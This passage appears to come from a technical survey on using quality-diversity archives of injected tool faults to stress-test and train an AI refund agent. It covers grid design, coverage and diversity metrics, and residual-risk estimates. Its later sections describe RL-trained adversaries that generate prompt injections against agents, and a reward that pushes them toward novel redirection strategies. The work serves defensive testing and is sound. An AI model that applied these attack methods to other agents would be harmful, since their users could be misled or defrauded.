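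On the other hand, the settings are weak predictors of the outcome of a particular run. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, the type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in whether an agent fabricated an answer, and the choice of model about 4%. Truncated data led to fabrication in 38% of runs, compared with 15% for denied permission, so the type matters, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. An archive built only on settings could collect many faults that the agent mishandles in the same way.

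A few checks can help a tester decide whether to include an axis. The most basic is whether its values can be computed. Mouret and Clune require a function that gives every item a value on every axis, though computing that value may take many steps. The function can read persistence from a schedule, but to determine whether the agent "ignored the result", it has to run the agent and then ask a judge.

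The value should also be repeatable. For example, a fault might make the agent adopt a false total in 60% of rollouts and stop in the other 40%. If the archive uses the most common response in five rollouts, the fault is placed in the adoption cell 68% of the time. Two separate evaluations would then agree on the cell 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 57% of the time, even with a perfect judge. Evaluating a sample of faults twice would reveal this inconsistency before the search begins.

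An axis shouldn't measure the same thing as the fitness. *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) describes the features in a MAP-Elites archive as recording how an item solves a problem, often independently of how well it does so. If fitness is the agent's failure rate, an axis that runs from "recovers" to "fails" repeats it, and half the grid will hold faults that are weak by definition. Kaynar and colleagues' three outcomes have the same flaw, but removing "correct" would leave two usable values, a false answer and an honest failure.

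Mutation also has to be able to reach the cells. An adversary can make a one-off fault permanent by changing a setting, but it can't directly make the agent invent a reference number. No model in ToolFailBench fabricated details on more than 2.5% of the tasks that needed a tool, so a fabrication cell there would be very hard to fill. Truncated data would make that cell much easier to fill. A tester can check whether mutation reaches new cells by mutating a few faults from each cell and counting how many of the results land in a different one.

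The most important check is whether different cells require the agent to learn different things. The direct test is to train the agent on one cell and see whether its failures in a neighbouring cell also disappear. If they do, the two cells can be merged. Mazumder and Lia's automatic retries were a small version of this test because they fixed timeouts but did not help with stale data.

Response axes do well on this last check but badly on most of the others, so they are a poor basis for cells. A sensible compromise is to define the cells by fault settings, use the required lesson to decide how finely to divide them, and store the agent's responses as a note with each elite.

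### From 324 cells to 12

A constructed grid for the refund agent shows how much the choice matters. It has six kinds of fault: timeouts, permission errors, delays, missing data, wrong data and misreported payments, which include both hidden payments and false confirmations. Two visibilities, three timings, three persistences and three severities bring the total to

6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 cells.

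Filling all 324 cells would take 324 × 20 × 5 = 32,400 rollouts, at an average of 20 candidates per cell and five rollouts per candidate.

Many of these cells can never be filled. A timeout can't be silent and has no error size, while wrong data is always silent. A misreported payment can only happen at the refund call.

| Kind | Visibilities | Timings | Persistences | Severities | Possible cells |
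|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission error | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Delay | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Missing data | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Wrong data | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Misreported payment | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

That leaves 132 cells and 13,200 rollouts, which is still a lot for an agent that makes several model calls per rollout. Merging cells provides the remaining reduction. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) treats this as a normal step, since users may combine several feature values in one cell to suit their computing resources.

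The grid can omit delays, since agents in Iannillo's tests waited them out, and a delay long enough to cause trouble becomes a timeout. It can also omit severity, because there is little evidence that severity changes the lesson, and the search will look for the most effective error size within each cell anyway. Timeouts, permission errors and missing data that comes with a warning can share cells if the grid records whether repeating the call clears the problem. Each remaining kind of fault is then either always explicit or always silent, so visibility no longer needs its own axis.

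The refund agent makes so few calls that "several calls" and "every call" are nearly the same, which leaves two levels of persistence. The useful timings are before, during and after payment. If search results list order totals, and orders list item prices and past refunds, the grid shrinks to 12 cells.

| Stage | What the tool returns | Clears on a repeat call? | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
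| Before payment | Error | Yes | Try again |
| Before payment | Error | No | Get the total from another source |
| Before payment | Missing data | Yes | Notice the gap and read again |
| Before payment | Missing data | No | Fill the gap from another source |
| Before payment | Wrong data | Yes | Notice the conflict and read again |
| Before payment | Wrong data | No | Use the total that the item prices support |
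| Payment | Error, nothing paid | Yes | Check for a refund, then try again |
| Payment | Error, nothing paid | No | Check, then hand over to a person |
| Payment | Error, refund paid | Either | Check, then stop |
| Payment | Confirmation, nothing paid | Yes | Check, then refund again |
| Payment | Confirmation, nothing paid | No | Check, then hand over to a person |
| After payment | Missing or wrong data | Either | Compare with earlier results before paying more |

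The two payment errors need separate cells, even though the agent may see the same message for both. If they shared a cell, the adversary would keep only the version that defeats the agent more often. If that were always the error that hides a completed payment, an agent trained on the archive could learn never to retry a refund, and customers whose refunds had failed would not get their money back.

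At the original five rollouts per candidate, 12 cells require 1,200 rollouts. It would be better to use some of the saved rollouts to improve reliability. Running 20 rollouts per candidate raises the total to 4,800, about 15% of the original figure, and makes a fault much less likely to take over a cell by luck.

Merging has drawbacks, as *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020) found with an archive of game levels. Searches that used only two features still produced many good levels, but when the researchers left out one particular feature, the search covered that feature's whole range without finding high-quality levels anywhere in it. Here, merging would most likely lose the distinction between tools, which the six-cell archive also lacked. Keeping separate elites for the order-reading and search tools in each of the six cells before payment would raise the number of elites to 18 and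 the number of rollouts to 7,200, which is probably worthwhile.

The tester can then use the notes on the agent's responses to correct the grid. If half of a cell's failures come from agents that never checked the total and half from agents that checked it but still paid the wrong amount, that cell contains two lessons and may need splitting. When the agent changes, the tester can rerun the 18 elites 20 times each, for 360 rollouts, and update the notes without moving any fault to a different cell.

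## Measuring coverage

Once an archive has a grid, researchers usually sum up its contents in two numbers: coverage, which is the share of cells that meet a stated condition, and the QD-score. For a grid of M cells, N of them filled,

coverage = (number of cells that meet the condition) / M,

QD-score = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N,

where fᵢ is the fitness of the elite in the i-th filled cell. Wang and colleagues measured their red-teaming archive this way.

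*Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales each fitness before adding it up:

rescaled fitness = (fᵢ − lowest fitness) / (highest fitness − lowest fitness).

This rescaling keeps an elite with negative fitness from lowering the total, but it only works if every archive uses the same lowest and highest values. If each archive were rescaled by its own values, one with failure rates of 10%, 15% and 20% would score 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the same as one with rates of 50%, 75% and 100%. Failure rates already run from 0 to 1, so a fault archive's total can be their sum without rescaling.

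### One archive, four percentages

Suppose a fault grid has 48 cells. Eight are impossible to fill, such as those for a silent timeout, which leaves 40. The search has tried at least one fault in 30 cells and made the agent fail in 18 of those.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cells tried | 30/40 | 75% |
| Possible cells with a failure | 18/40 | 45% |
| All cells with a failure | 18/48 | 37.5% |
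| Tried cells with a failure | 18/30 | 60% |

A paper could call any of these measures "coverage". Impossible cells lower the figure further on a fine grid. In the refund agent's 324-cell grid, only 132 cells were possible, so even a perfect search would have covered 41%. The tester should list the impossible cells before the search starts, because afterwards it is tempting to list every cell the search failed to fill.

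The 22 possible cells without a failure also need to be split into 12 where the agent handled everything the search tried and ten about which nothing is known.

The phrase "with a failure" also needs a definition. If the agent fails 5% of its clean runs by chance, a harmless fault tested in 20 rollouts has a 64% chance of showing at least one failure. A cell should therefore count only if the agent fails clearly more often with its fault than in clean runs.

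In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) report coverage with and without a quality threshold. They used MAP-Elites to vary the prompts given to four small language models, with the number of worked examples and the depth of reasoning as axes. On a logical deduction task, the search filled 84% to 100% of the cells, depending on the model. Only 20% held a prompt that answered more than 55% of the questions correctly, and none of those prompts included worked examples.

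The 55% threshold was easier to pass on the other tasks, most of which had two possible answers. Each score came from 50 questions, so on a two-answer task, a prompt that made the model guess at random would pass about a quarter of the time. Such a prompt would be very unlikely to pass on the logical deduction task, which had three possible answers. The threshold may therefore explain some of the gap between tasks.

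### Coarse cells and weak elites

Merging cells can raise coverage without adding any faults. If the tester merges the 40 possible cells into ten blocks of four, and each block contains at least one of the 18 failing cells, coverage rises from 45% to 100%.

Cell size can change which method looks best. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) reran a standard test problem on a 500 × 500 grid instead of a 100 × 100 one. CMA-ME, the version of MAP-Elites with directed mutation, had performed worse on the coarse grid because its small searches restarted too often. On the fine grid, it beat both MAP-Elites variants in the comparison.

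The QD-score has a different weakness, since many low-fitness elites can outweigh a few strong ones. Forty faults that each defeat the agent 20% of the time score 8.0, while ten faults that each defeat it 75% of the time score 7.5. GPT-5-Mini's archive outscored GPT-OSS-20B's this way. Reporting the average and highest fitness alongside the QD-score would reveal the difference.

### Tried, exploited and repaired

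After training the agent on the archive, the tester may want to know how safe it has become. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) worked out what coverage can and can't establish about safety after such training. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution so that other systems can pick or reinforce good reasoning. Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that make a correct maths solution wrong but raise its score. An edit's severity is the size of that rise, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a tool fault, severity could be the increase in failure rate over the clean baseline.

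They separate three notions of coverage, each a share of the M cells:

- Visitation coverage counts cells in which the search has scored at least one valid candidate.
- Exploit coverage counts cells whose elite is a confirmed exploit, meaning its severity exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Repair coverage counts cells in which, after training, no possible attack exceeds a stated severity ε.

Repair coverage is much harder to establish than the others because it depends on every attack that belongs in the cell, including untried ones. A search can only show that severity is at least as high as that of the worst attack it found. Training on one fault from a cell doesn't repair the cell. A new search that finds nothing is encouraging, but it doesn't prove an upper limit on severity.

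If a tester does have such limits, their finite-cell theorem says what follows. Let ρ be the repair coverage, U the worst severity before training among the unrepaired cells, and ζ the largest increase that training caused in any of those cells. Then, after training,

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ,

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ),

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ.

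The proof splits the cells into repaired and unrepaired groups and applies the known limit to each. The term ζ is there because training a neural network on some faults can make it worse at handling others.

For example, suppose training has repaired 36 of the 40 possible cells to a severity of at most 0.10. The other four started with severities of up to 0.80, and training added at most 0.05 to any of them. The average severity over the grid is then at most 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.175, and at most 10% of cells exceed 0.10, but the worst cell could still be at 0.85.

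The average weights all cells equally. If real tools time out far more often than they return wrong totals, the tester can instead weight each cell by how often its faults occur in practice, and the argument still holds.

### Why high coverage can hide a severe fault

Shihab and Afrin prove that the worst remaining severity need not fall as coverage rises, so repairing 90% of the cells does not guarantee removing 90% of the danger. Suppose every cell starts at the same maximum severity, and all but one are repaired perfectly, with no side effects. The last cell is still at maximum severity, so the worst case hasn't improved. This can happen at any coverage below 100%, however many cells the grid has.

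They also demonstrated the point on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. The grid had many mild cells and a few smooth peaks, the highest with a severity of 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid and, after each budget of evaluations, set the severity of every cell it had found to 0.0167, as if training had worked perfectly there.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst remaining severity |
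|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

The worst case did not change between 55% and 82% coverage. At 96%, the proportional rule predicts about 0.06, a tenth of the true figure. The researchers assigned these repairs by hand, so the experiment tests the arithmetic but not how well real training works.

### A bound based on distance

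To limit the worst case, a tester needs to know how far an untested fault can be from a tested one. Shihab and Afrin's metric-cover theorem uses a set B of audited attacks, each with a severity of at most ε after training. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to its nearest audited one. L is a limit on how fast severity can change, so two attacks at distance d differ in severity by at most L × d. Then

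worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

This holds because every attack lies within distance r of some audited attack with a severity of at most ε, and moving from the audited attack to the other can add at most L × r. With ε = 0.10, L = 0.5 and r = 0.4, no attack can have a severity above 0.30. Any margin of error in the audit adds to this limit.

Shihab and Afrin applied this formula to measured values from their real archive, which had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. Auditing the top five, ten, 15 or 20 cells gave the same figure, 0.48. The figure dropped to 0.02 only when they audited all 25, because the distance to an unaudited kind of edit stays large however many sizes of the other kinds the tester audits. Shihab and Afrin stress that neither figure is a guarantee, partly because their L was only the steepest change they observed and their distance compared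 cells instead of complete attacks.

For tool faults, these requirements look nearly impossible to meet. The distance measure would have to account for the whole situation, including the customer's request, the affected tool, when the fault occurs and the exact response. It would have to place two identical error messages far apart if the payment had gone through in one case but not in the other.

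Severity would also have to change smoothly, which a cut-off such as free delivery above $50 prevents. For a $45 order, a false total of $49.99 does no harm, but one of $50.01 wrongly grants free delivery. Severity can therefore jump from 0 to 1 over two cents, which makes L at least 50 per dollar. The bound would then be informative only if every possible total were within about a cent of an audited one.

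The audit also needs an upper limit on each fault's failure rate. An agent that doesn't fail in 20 rollouts of a fault could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. If the limit has to hold for 40 audited faults at once, it rises to about 28%. A fault from a family nobody has thought of may not be near anything in the audit. Testers can realistically use coverage to describe averages over a declared grid, and they should list the untested cells by name instead of reporting only a percentage.

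### Measures that don't need cells

Coverage depends heavily on the grid, so a second measure of variety is a useful check. One option is T-MAP's count of distinct action sequences, but it works poorly for silent faults. An agent that refunds $89.60 makes the same calls in the same order as one that correctly refunds $64.00, so the count would have to include the important arguments as well as the tool names.

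Mean pairwise distance, which Tava's attack diversity retention is based on, can be higher for a set with fewer fault families. In a hypothetical example with two large sets, the first contains two equally common families at distance 1 from each other. Half of all pairs are at distance 1 and the rest at 0, so the mean is 0.5. The second contains ten equally common families, each at distance 0.5 from the others. About 90% of its pairs are from different families, so its mean is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

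The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many completely different items a set is worth. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of n items, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

A thousand identical timeouts score 1. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the two-family set above scores 2.0 and the ten-family set 5.3, so the set with more families scores higher, as it should. The score also drops when one family dominates. A set that is 90% timeouts and 10% wrong totals, with no similarity between the two, scores about 1.4.

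*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, the order q, that controls how much rare items count. The ordinary score has q = 1. For the 90/10 set, q = 0.5 gives a score of 1.6 and an infinite q gives 1.1. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. A tester who suspects collapse could report one score from that range and one at infinite order.

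Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of this sort in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 items each, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. They then tested whether each measure ranked five sets in the right order. Some sets contained simulated points, and others contained Wikipedia sentences categorized by topic.

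Mean pairwise distance did well on the simulated points, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on real text. The Vendi score beat it on all three tasks in both settings, and Graph Entropy did best overall. No measure was consistently reliable on real text, where even Graph Entropy's correlation averaged 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all.

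Mean pairwise distance also depended on the embedding. It detected evenness poorly with one model and well with another, and embeddings built to capture writing style couldn't measure variety of topic. A fault archive doesn't need an embedding, because it can compute similarity from the faults' settings. For example, each setting two faults share (kind, tool, moment, persistence) could add 0.25 to their similarity. The tester still has to choose the weights, which takes some of the same judgement as designing the grid. The score should also cover only faults that make the agent fail, since a varied collection of harmless faults is worth little.

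### Combinations of settings

Software testers have another way to measure variety. They list the factors that describe a test, each with a few possible values, and ask which combinations of values the tests include:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that appear in some test / all possible combinations of t values.

With t = 2, coverage is measured over every pair of values. A permanent fault on the search tool before payment covers the pairs "permanent, search tool", "permanent, before payment" and "search tool, before payment".

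A covering array is a set of tests that contains every combination of t values. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two factors of three values and two factors of two values. These factors have 36 full combinations before any forbidden ones are excluded, but nine tests cover all the permitted pairs. Standard tools can generate covering arrays.

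T-way coverage is attractive when rollouts are scarce. In the 324-cell fault grid, the two largest factors had six and three values, so covering all pairs could take as few as 18 faults if every combination were possible. But covering all pairs can miss failures that depend on more than two values. Suppose the agent overpays only when a wrong total is permanent, comes from the order-reading tool and arrives before payment. A set of faults can include every pair of those values without combining all of them. Like visitation coverage, t-way coverage counts what the tester tried, whether or not the agent failed.

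### Estimating what remains unseen

None of these measures accounts for failures outside the list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey rainforest insects, and they use statistics to estimate how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied those statistics to software testing, with each distinct program behaviour as a species.

The basic tool is the Good-Turing estimate:

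chance that the next test shows something new ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a tester injects 400 faults, drawn independently from a fixed random generator, and sorts the agent's failures into kinds. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next injection shows a new kind of failure is about 12/400, or 3%. The reasoning is that each of those 12 runs would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other 399.

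A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are still missing from the number seen once and the number seen twice (f₂):

missing kinds ≈ (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂).

If six kinds of fault appeared twice, about 12 more remain undiscovered. This estimate is best read as a minimum, because there may be any number of extremely rare kinds.

Böhme tried both on a week-long test of an image library. The testing program, a fuzzer, generated hundreds of millions of inputs and recorded which paths they took through the code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach, by the formula's estimate. After a day, the estimate was 98%, and the remaining six days added only about two points. Without the estimate, the tester would have seen only a rising count of paths and would have had no good reason to stop.

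The 3% is much less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good-Turing estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the truth. For 400 injections and 95% confidence, this comes to about 26 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any mix of failures, so it is very cautious, and the true error will usually be smaller. But getting it down to three points would take nearly 29,000 injections.

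Another problem is that one run can reveal several kinds of fault at once, as when the refund agent overpays and then tells the customer the wrong amount. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) count the runs that contain a kind seen only once, instead of counting the kinds themselves. If the 12 kinds came from nine runs, the estimate falls from 3% to 2.25%. On eight real programs, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of its original size.

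Testers also tend to check the estimate as they go and stop once it looks low enough, so they can end up stopping when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit for AI agents that remains valid however often the tester checks. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a Good-Turing limit that made no allowance for repeated checks.

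Li and colleagues let the tester decide what makes a failure new. Among other options, they suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't prevent it, which suits a fault archive well. They also extend the method to imperfect automatic judges and to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use. The second extension matters because all these estimates cover only the faults the generator can produce, at the rates it produces them, so they leave out hidden payments if the generator never creates any.

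### When an adversary picks the faults

The estimates assume that tests are drawn independently from the same distribution. An adversary violates this assumption because it uses each result to choose the next fault.

If the adversary keeps injecting the same kind of fault, the estimate becomes far too reassuring. Suppose it adds 4,000 timeouts after the 400 random injections. The same 12 kinds of fault have still appeared exactly once, so the estimate drops from 3% to 12/4,400, or under 0.3%, even though the tester has learned nothing about other faults. The lower figure is correct only as a prediction that the adversary will inject another timeout.

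The formula also doesn't allow for the chance of a discovery going up during the search. This can happen because, when the search discovers a new kind of failure, it mutates that fault and becomes more likely to find related kinds. In Böhme's week-long test, the fuzzer kept any input that reached new code and built on it. Around the sixth hour it reached a large group of new paths, and the estimated share of paths found, which had looked high, fell steeply.

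Böhme was fairly optimistic in 2018 because such surges became rarer as the test went on. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers, and they proposed corrected ones. A tester who relies on the usual estimates might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

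Another suggestion is to wait until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback has little influence by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this, partly on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. It predates the results, so it leaves the question open.

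A fault archive can avoid the issue with two separate budgets. The adversary uses one to find strong faults. The other is for a few hundred independent draws from a fixed generator. The results of these draws never go back to the adversary, and only they are used to estimate what remains unseen.

### Comparing two methods

To check whether an archive finds more varied faults than random injection, a tester needs to put both methods' results on one shared grid, because each method may store its results differently. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) places every method's current population on the same predefined grid each time it records results. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) also uses a shared grid, but fills it with everything a method has generated during training.

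These choices can favour different methods. An adversary that tried many families early on and then collapsed would still get full credit for them on a grid that accumulates results, but not on one that starts afresh. The accumulating grid suits a tester who plans to save every fault, while the fresh one is better for judging what the adversary would produce next. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports a Vendi score alongside coverage of a fixed set of Voronoi cells, so its comparison doesn't depend only on the cells.

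Each method also needs the same number of rollouts. Clean runs, retests of elites and fairness checks count toward that number because they all run the agent. The comparison should include random injection, which can be hard to beat on a small grid. In Shihab and Afrin's 25-cell archive, random edits found exploits in slightly more cells than MAP-Elites did.

Several seeds are necessary because one lucky discovery can open up a whole region of the grid. Santos and colleagues found that MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the cells with good prompts in 21 of 28 cases, while random search did so in six. The overall pattern is convincing, but they ran each method only once per model and task, so the result for any single pair could be chance. They also tested significance by comparing cell counts, but cells aren't independent when many elites descend from the same parent.

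Rollouts on the same task aren't independent, so Shihab and Afrin calculated their margin of error by resampling whole maths problems. They found exploits for 16.8% of 107 problems, with an interval from 10.3% to 24.3%. Counting only score increases above 0.05 halved the rate to 8.4%, and counting only those above 0.1 reduced it to 3.7%.

Success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many red-teaming comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If one paper reports the average success rate per try and another reports whether any try succeeded, the second paper's attack will look far stronger even if the two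 attacks are identical.

Chouldechova and colleagues also separate picking the most promising of several answers from deciding whether it counts as a success, though a single judge often does both. Such a judge will pick out its own false alarms and then confirm them. The same happens when one judge both steers an archive search and scores the result, so the final comparison needs a judge that was not used in the search, and fresh rollouts. For the refund agent, the search could use a language model's verdict and the final test could check the shop's database.

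### Figures to report

A reader can interpret a fault archive properly if its report includes:

- the number of cells in the grid, and how many are possible, tried and failing, with the threshold for a failure;
- the names of the possible cells that nobody has tried;
- the average and highest failure rates of the elites on fresh rollouts, next to the clean baseline and the QD-score;
- the Vendi score of the faults that cause failures, with its order and the rule for similarity;
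- the estimated chance of a new kind of failure, with the number of independent injections and the generator that produced them;
- the total number of rollouts, the number of seeds and the spread between them;
- the judge used in the search and the one used in the final test.

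## Whether training on a varied set makes agents more robust

Training on an archive is worthwhile only if the agent also gets better at handling faults it wasn't trained on. Several studies have found that models resist new attacks better after training on a more varied set. There is much less evidence that a quality-diversity archive is the best source of that variety, and nobody appears to have tested this with tool faults.

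### A training loop around an archive

A constructed loop for the refund agent, using the 12-cell grid, could run as follows:

1. The adversary searches while the agent stays fixed, until most cells hold a fault that defeats it.
2. The system draws a batch of 48 tasks. Twelve are clean, and the other 36 use each cell's elite three times, on different customer requests.
3. The agent attempts each task eight times and trains on the results.
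4. The system uses the same rollouts to update each fault's failure rate.
5. Faults that the agent now handles reliably move to a reserve, and the adversary looks for replacements.
6. Every few updates, the system retests the reserve and brings back any fault that defeats the agent again.

Step 2 samples by cell because sampling by fitness would favour the strongest faults and could bring back the imbalance that the archive was meant to prevent. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time on each of ten elites and 90% of the time on each of two others. Sampling in proportion to failure rate would give the last two 64% of the fault slots. They are no more useful for training than the other ten, because at either failure rate a group of eight rollouts has a 43% chance of giving identical rewards, and so no training signal.

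Sampling by cell has the opposite weakness, since it gives a full share to cells whose elites rarely work. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) suggests that this is wasteful. It trained one model on the 16 strongest attacks per harmful request, picked from 1,000 candidates, and another on the 16 weakest. The first model reached 78% robustness and the second 39%. Training on a single strong attack per request gave 46%, still better than the 16 weak ones. A reasonable rule is therefore to choose the cell first, but skip cells whose elite no longer causes failures.

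The right share of clean tasks is less clear. *PIPETTE*, the study of prompt injection, used 25%. In Tava's experiments, each defender update used up to 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) made 30% of the training data for its tool-using agents faulty by default, and found that gains levelled off or fell slightly when the faulty share grew too large. Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, saw no such decline. Their agent scored 64.3% on clean tasks after training only on altered tasks and 65.8% after training on a half-clean mix, with a margin of error of 6.5 points. However, their tasks need only one correct tool call, so an over-cautious agent has little to abandon.

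Wu and colleagues made random tool calls return a "not available" error during training. Their agent tolerated low error rates, but its test results clearly fell when the rate reached 10%. That rate is per call, not per task, so a run with ten tool calls has a 65% chance of at least one error.

### Retiring faults without forgetting them

Stored failure rates go out of date whenever the agent changes. Röpke and colleagues update them from training rollouts. This needs no extra rollouts but misses faults that rarely come up, so the system has to retest those separately.

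One way to retire solved items comes from programming. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. For each programming question, a store called the Mistake Book holds tests that earlier programs failed. After each training step, the system adds the tests that the new programs failed and removes the stored tests that they passed. The programming model's reward is

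reward = (pass rate on stored tests + average pass rate on new tests) / 2.

A program that passes 90% of the new tests but only 40% of the stored ones gets a reward of 0.65, so the model can't get a high reward by adapting only to the latest tests.

Without the Mistake Book, the smallest model's score on HumanEval+, a standard programming benchmark, fell from 72.69 to 69.66. Its average over three benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 55.78, although its score on one of them rose slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting. Their rule protects against this only partly, because a test leaves the store once the programs pass it. If the model later forgets how to pass that test, it returns to the store only if the test-writing model happens to produce it again.

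The loop for the refund agent therefore has a reserve. The rule for adding faults to it also needs to allow for luck. An agent that handles a fault 80% of the time will succeed in four out of four rollouts 41% of the time, but in 20 out of 20 only about 1% of the time. The reserve can be small if it keeps a few faults per cell. Retesting the agent on those faults shows whether training on wrong totals has made it worse at timeouts.

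### A stronger adversary and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, provides the most direct evidence that variety matters for agents. It used two existing adversaries, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both write prompt injections using reinforcement learning. It ran each one on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal and saved every injection that worked.

They then trained fresh copies of the agent on each collection. They trained some with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They trained others with supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy successful recorded runs.

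The test used 40 task pairs from a different benchmark and three attacks that were not in the training data. One attack was fixed, and the other two were searches limited to about 250 attempts per pair. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks. Its last column gives the results for PIPETTE's own adversary.

| Agent | Training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
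|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B | Fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

During its own training against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the task pairs, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. It also collected more injections (7,132 versus 4,282). Yet after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's collection was more vulnerable than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, and the same was true in three of the four settings.

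Only one of those gaps is large. Each task pair is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 27.5% and 47.5% is eight pairs, while the other three are one or two pairs each. The results show that a more successful adversary doesn't necessarily produce better training data, but they are weak evidence that it usually produces worse data.

### Rewarding unfamiliar strategies

The *PIPETTE* researchers suspected that PISmith was applying the same few strategies to more tasks. To check, they developed an explainability score, which measures how well an adversary's known strategies account for a new attack. The calculation has four steps:

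1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. A method called sparse dictionary learning finds 32 basic strategies, d₁ to d₃₂, that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions.
4. For a new attack, the system finds the combination that best matches its description. A second language model reads the five most important strategies in that combination and rates how fully they explain the attack.

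The third step approximates each description x as

x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂,

with a penalty that keeps most of the weights γ at zero. The final rating runs from 0 to 1. A reworded version of an old attack should score close to 1, and an attack with an unfamiliar strategy close to 0.

For various points in training, the researchers built a dictionary from each adversary's successes up to then and scored how well it explained the fixed attack from the test. If an adversary kept finding relevant strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first 50 of its 250 steps, even as its collection of successes grew.

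PIPETTE's adversary gets an extra reward for strategies that its dictionary doesn't yet explain:

strategy-coverage reward = 1 − explainability score if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

A successful attack with an explainability score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. This reward has half the weight of the reward for success. Every 25 steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary, adding descriptions that score below 0.5. It also keeps descriptions from earlier rounds, so the adversary can't earn the reward again by returning to an old strategy.

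With this reward, the score on the unseen attack reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. The dictionary also needs no list of strategies in advance, which could suit faults that fit no existing family. A description such as "one tool contradicts another" would apply whatever the tool or amount. However, the score depends on a language model's ratings, which the researchers haven't checked against human judgements.

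The agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the least vulnerable in all four settings, but strategy coverage may not be the only reason. PIPETTE's collection of attacks was also the largest for both agents. Its adversary worked on 12 task pairs per step and the others on four each, so its attacks may have covered a wider range of tasks. The reported ablations remove parts of the defence training but keep the coverage reward, so they do not test that reward's effect. The researchers do not claim that low strategy coverage was the sole cause of the weaker defences.

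### Robustness and finished work

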